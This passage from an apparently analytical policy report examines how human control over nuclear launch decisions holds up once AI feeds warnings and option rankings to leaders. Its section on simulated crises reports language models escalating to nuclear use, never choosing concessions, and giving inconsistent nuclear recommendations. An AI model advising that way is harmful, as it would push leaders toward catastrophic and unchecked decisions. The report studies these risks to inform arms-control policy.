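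Russia's complaint about definitions is sound, though it may also be an excuse. Russia's own report uses the phrase "a decisive role", which is no better defined than the terms Russia rejected. American officials make the same complaint about other countries' proposals. Stewart told Kimball and Giacomo that the Russian and Chinese draft treaty on weapons in space was "unenforceable" because governments had not agreed what a weapon in space is. None of the wordings in the table would pass that test. Vague terms do less harm in a political pledge than in a treaty, but they allow seven governments to endorse human control while meaning different things by it.

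### From the review conference to Shenzhen

The 2026 NPT review conference was the obvious place for the P5 to turn these national statements into a common one, since all five attended and three had put human control in their reports. It ended on 22 May without an agreed document. According to Perry World House, the chair could not get consensus even after cutting the draft down to the treaty's most basic principles. The failure is therefore weak evidence of disagreement over human control in particular. But it left the P5 with separate statements, and the states without nuclear weapons with no joint text to hold them to.

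The UN General Assembly's 2025 resolution on nuclear command systems offered another way to endorse human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. No nuclear-armed state voted for it, although seven of them accept that principle in their own words. The resolution also covered other matters and looked ahead to abolition, so states that voted against it did not necessarily oppose human control. But the result suggests that these governments want to write the rule themselves.

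President Trump issued a memorandum on AI and national security on 5 June 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says humans control the bomb. The code doesn't know that yet* (2026), it orders the Pentagon to adopt advanced AI faster while keeping it reliable, steerable, controllable and accountable. It also gives the department 90 days to revise its directive on autonomous weapons so that AI respects the chain of command. Because the president heads that chain, a system that launched nuclear weapons by itself would violate it, but a system could shape what the president believes about an attack without violating it.

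Trump and Xi discussed AI at two summits later in the year. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). China's summary of those talks, as described in Stan's *'Always under human control'* (2026), mentioned continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing the misuse of AI. The channel is the closest thing so far to the follow-up Sullivan had in mind, but it is about AI safety, and neither account says it will cover nuclear questions.

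Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026) also quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

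A nuclear strike is a major military operation, so Bessent's rule covers the case that Biden and Xi addressed, along with many others. It is also looser, because "involved", the word Jenkins used with VOA, means less than control. Taken literally, Bessent's first sentence has AI making the decisions with people taking part, the reverse of what the Lima sentence requires. He was speaking on television, and it would be unfair to read his remarks like a treaty, but they are the main American evidence of what Trump and Xi agreed. On the Chinese side, *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026), a Russian-language report by the state news agency Xinhua, has Xi saying of AI in general that the two countries should ensure it always remains under human control. No published text has come to light in which Trump and Xi repeat the sentence on nuclear weapons.

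Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, joined them in Shenzhen the same day, so the leaders of the three largest nuclear powers met together. Their joint declaration, printed in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), has four points. In the last, they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI or human control, although all three governments had already endorsed the principle of human control separately and the United States had spent years asking the other two to join it in doing so. Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that the dialogue has no timetable, and Putin told journalists that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration.

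## What human control requires once AI informs the decision

Governments have written mostly about the moment a leader decides, but much of what determines a nuclear decision happens earlier. American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions (Shanahan 2025). Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems carry out these functions, and the US Air Force alone owns more than a hundred of them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, by the Stanford researcher Lin (2025), gives examples of where AI might help. The first four uses in the table are his, and this report adds the fifth, routing orders.

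| Function | What it covers | Possible use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining forces and weapons | Predicting which missile parts will soon fail |
| Planning | Writing and revising plans for nuclear employment | Finding the best flight path for a cruise missile |
| Situation monitoring | Collecting and assessing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Combining sensor data that could signal an air attack |
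| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear employment | Proposing courses of action to commanders |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to fire, stop, disable or destroy weapons | Sending an order through the links that survive an attack |

American commanders mainly want AI to help them process large volumes of data and decide faster. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, told the Senate in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, told the House that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission and helped it interpret "vast data streams" (quoted in Kimball, 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). Correll's statement doesn't show which of the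 five functions already use AI, because the command's mission is wider than NC3. The direction is clearer, since integrating NC3 is one of five lines of effort in the Pentagon's programme for connecting sensors and commanders across the armed services, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026).

### Four test cases

Suppose an AI system reports incoming missiles and the president has minutes to respond. The Biden–Xi affirmation permits this because a person still decides, but the 2022 commitment also requires people to control the warning, since few actions are more critical to informing the president's decision than reporting an attack.

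Lin describes an extreme version, in which an automated chain turns satellite and radar data into a high-confidence recommendation for the leader. He thinks this "technically satisfies" a requirement for a human in the loop. It does satisfy the Biden–Xi sentence, but the 2022 commitment looks stricter than he allows, because in his example nobody controls anything until the recommendation arrives. His claim that governments have left it unclear whether "the loop" includes early warning is more convincing.

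An incident from November 1979 shows why a person is needed at that stage. Somebody loaded a training tape into an operational American warning computer, which then displayed a realistic attack. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have classified the attack as real, since a good training tape imitates that data. Only someone who could consider information other than the sensor data would have recognised the mistake.

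Using a model to rank strike options is also compatible with the Biden–Xi affirmation, but the 2022 commitment doesn't settle whether it is allowed. Ranking clearly informs the decision, so the commitment requires human control over it, but the three governments never said how close that control must be. Having an officer check the list might be enough to meet the commitment. The officer can see which options the model proposed but may not have time to work out which ones it left out, and the president then chooses from a list that software has already shortened.

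Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, wants the Pentagon to use models in this way. In *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, Peters (2026) imagines American forces destroying a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. His hypothetical model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat these figures as one input among others, and people would still make the decision.

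Peters argues that if models can predict an adversary better than people can, "it's irresponsible not to use them". But it is hard to see how anyone could test this. Lin advises caution where there is no known right answer to compare an output with, and there has been no series of nuclear exchanges against which to check a figure of 10%. A model's output might still include a reaction that the planners had missed, but its percentages deserve much less trust.

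The third case is Vaddi's scenario, in which autonomous carriers choose among the targets after a single presidential approval. The 2022 commitment forbids this, unless a government argues that choosing where a nuclear weapon lands is not critical to executing the decision. The Biden–Xi affirmation does not settle whether it is allowed. McGuire told ChinaTalk that he would probably accept a "bright line" against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future, since they might add little to existing missiles and crewed aircraft. This is hard to reconcile with his expectation that AI may make some of the later decisions once a nuclear war has begun.

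A system like Perimeter, built to retaliate if the leaders are dead, breaks the 2022 commitment unless surviving officers have to approve the launch. The Biden–Xi affirmation doesn't settle this case either, because one could argue that the leader who switched the system on had already made the decision and attached a condition to it. McGuire believes Russia has such a system because its leaders do not trust their own people to carry out a launch order. He sees little use for one in the United States, which trains its crews to carry out that order and has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders.

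Neither text covers AI outside nuclear systems. Lin imagines an AI system authorized to attack the satellites that guide an enemy's conventional weapons. If those satellites also support the enemy's nuclear forces, the enemy's leaders may see the attack as a strategic threat and respond, even though AI played no part in any nuclear decision.

### Keeping the decision but losing control of it

Some people think the worry is misplaced because leaders will never delegate this choice. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that politicians trust their own judgment too much to surrender the decision or blindly follow a machine's advice. A democratic leader who proposed delegating it would face a public outcry. In China, launch authority rests with one man, who also heads the Communist Party. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from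 the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

This is convincing about formal delegation but weaker on influence. Leaders can distrust a machine's advice only if they know a machine produced it. Shanahan warned in 2025 that AI in ordinary intelligence and surveillance systems might shape leaders' understanding of events without their knowledge. In *Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Operations* (2026), he said that the most consequential dangers may come less from AI directly controlling weapons than from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" and speeding up their decisions.

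Leaders may accept advice too readily even when they know it comes from AI. Evidence on this automation bias in armed forces is limited, but *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

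In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9%. For trials where the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups. They think military training probably helps, though their study design could not prove it.

These figures are encouraging, but they cover only rounds where participants could check the advice against the picture. The researchers left out the harder rounds, where the picture hid a key feature and nobody could tell whether the advice was right. A nuclear warning is more like the harder rounds, because the president cannot personally count the missiles. Lin adds that people generally cannot follow how an advanced machine-learning system reached its conclusion.

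A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Ignoring the machine can also be fatal. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

Checking anything takes time, and AI Frontiers expects hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre around sensors, to cut the time available to less than ten minutes. Leaders in a hurry tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Vaddi thinks software that detects an attack sooner could give the president more time to think. But the president gains that time only if planners do not use the earlier warning to prepare a faster response, and Cotton's phrase "accelerate decision-making" suggests they might.

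### Language models in simulated crises

The 2026 reports that language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated wars come from Payne (2026), *AI Arms and Influence*. Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side announced an intention and then chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other's choice. To simulate accidents, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing a nuclear move with a more extreme one.

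In 95% of the games at least one side reached what Payne labelled tactical nuclear use, and in 76% at least one reached strategic nuclear threats. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two games the accident rule raised GPT-5.2's lower choice to that level. No model picked any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline.

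The 95% figure may include games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon, because Payne counted every move above a certain level, and some of those moves are threats. His rules also rewarded escalation, because the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and enough territory won the game. No people played, so the study cannot support McGuire's remark that AI is "substantially more prone" than humans to use nuclear weapons in war games. An earlier study found models more aggressive than national security experts, but its war game had no nuclear options.

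In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test that more closely resembles giving advice. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but threatening to use them in 8% to 22%.

Arithmetic explains part of the gap between 2% and 95%. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and two players chose on each turn. If every choice carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of such games would include nuclear use. The deadlines and the rewards for escalation may explain much of the rest.

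Inconsistency may be the more troubling result for anyone who wants advice from a model. Jensen and colleagues put each question to each model five times, changing only the order of the options. In the crisis scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A president's staff who asked only once would not know that the model might answer differently the next time.

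Neither experiment included a human decision-maker, so they can't show whether a president would follow the advice. Simulations can, however, disprove a claim that a model is reliably restrained. Anyone who had tested GPT-5.2 only in Payne's open-ended games would have called it cautious. The results also apply to particular model versions, and Payne expected newer models to replace his three soon.

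### Giving the pledge content

Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, also thinks a human in the loop is necessary but not enough. The association's September 2026 editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, adds that governments have no means of holding one another to account. Based on the four cases, governments could start on the missing definitions by saying whether "critical" actions include assessing a warning and ranking options, and whether "the decision" means only the first use of nuclear weapons. They could do this without revealing anything about their forces.

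Kimball also wants "firebreaks", automated barriers that stop a command system from moving towards nuclear use without human approval. He would keep early-warning AI physically disconnected from launch authority and ban AI from selecting nuclear targets. Each government would report regularly to a standing group of experts. The disconnection would prevent AI from launching weapons on its own false alarm, but a president who believed the alarm could still order a launch.

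Shanahan's proposals address that danger more directly. He wants nuclear-armed states to study how AI affects every system connected to nuclear decisions, including conventional ones, and to have independent teams try to make those systems fail. American officials would have to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He sees clear value and little risk in some uses of AI, such as weapon safety, but thinks the studies might justify banning others.

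Lin considers an application less risky if mistakes cause little harm, similar commercial systems exist, people have time to review the output and can compare it with a known right answer, the rest of the system works without it, and somebody can limit the damage when it fails. Predicting which parts will wear out fits these criteria well, but ranking strike options during an attack fits them poorly.

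A considerable advantage of these assessments is that a government can carry them out alone, whereas Lin considers any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command "fundamentally unverifiable". Jenkins had seen the same difficulty. Inspectors cannot tell what a computer is doing without seeing its code, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Even with Kimball's reports, other countries would learn only what a government chose to disclose.

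Protected decision time may be easier to verify, because it depends on missiles as well as software. Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. A bare promise to wait would be as hard to check as a promise about AI, but Lin notes that a country without vulnerable missiles in silos would not need to launch on warning, and satellites can observe silos. He takes no position on scrapping these missiles. Doing so would be a major concession, since a government would give up a whole class of weapons, but a president who did not have to decide within minutes could ask where a warning came from and wait for someone to check it.
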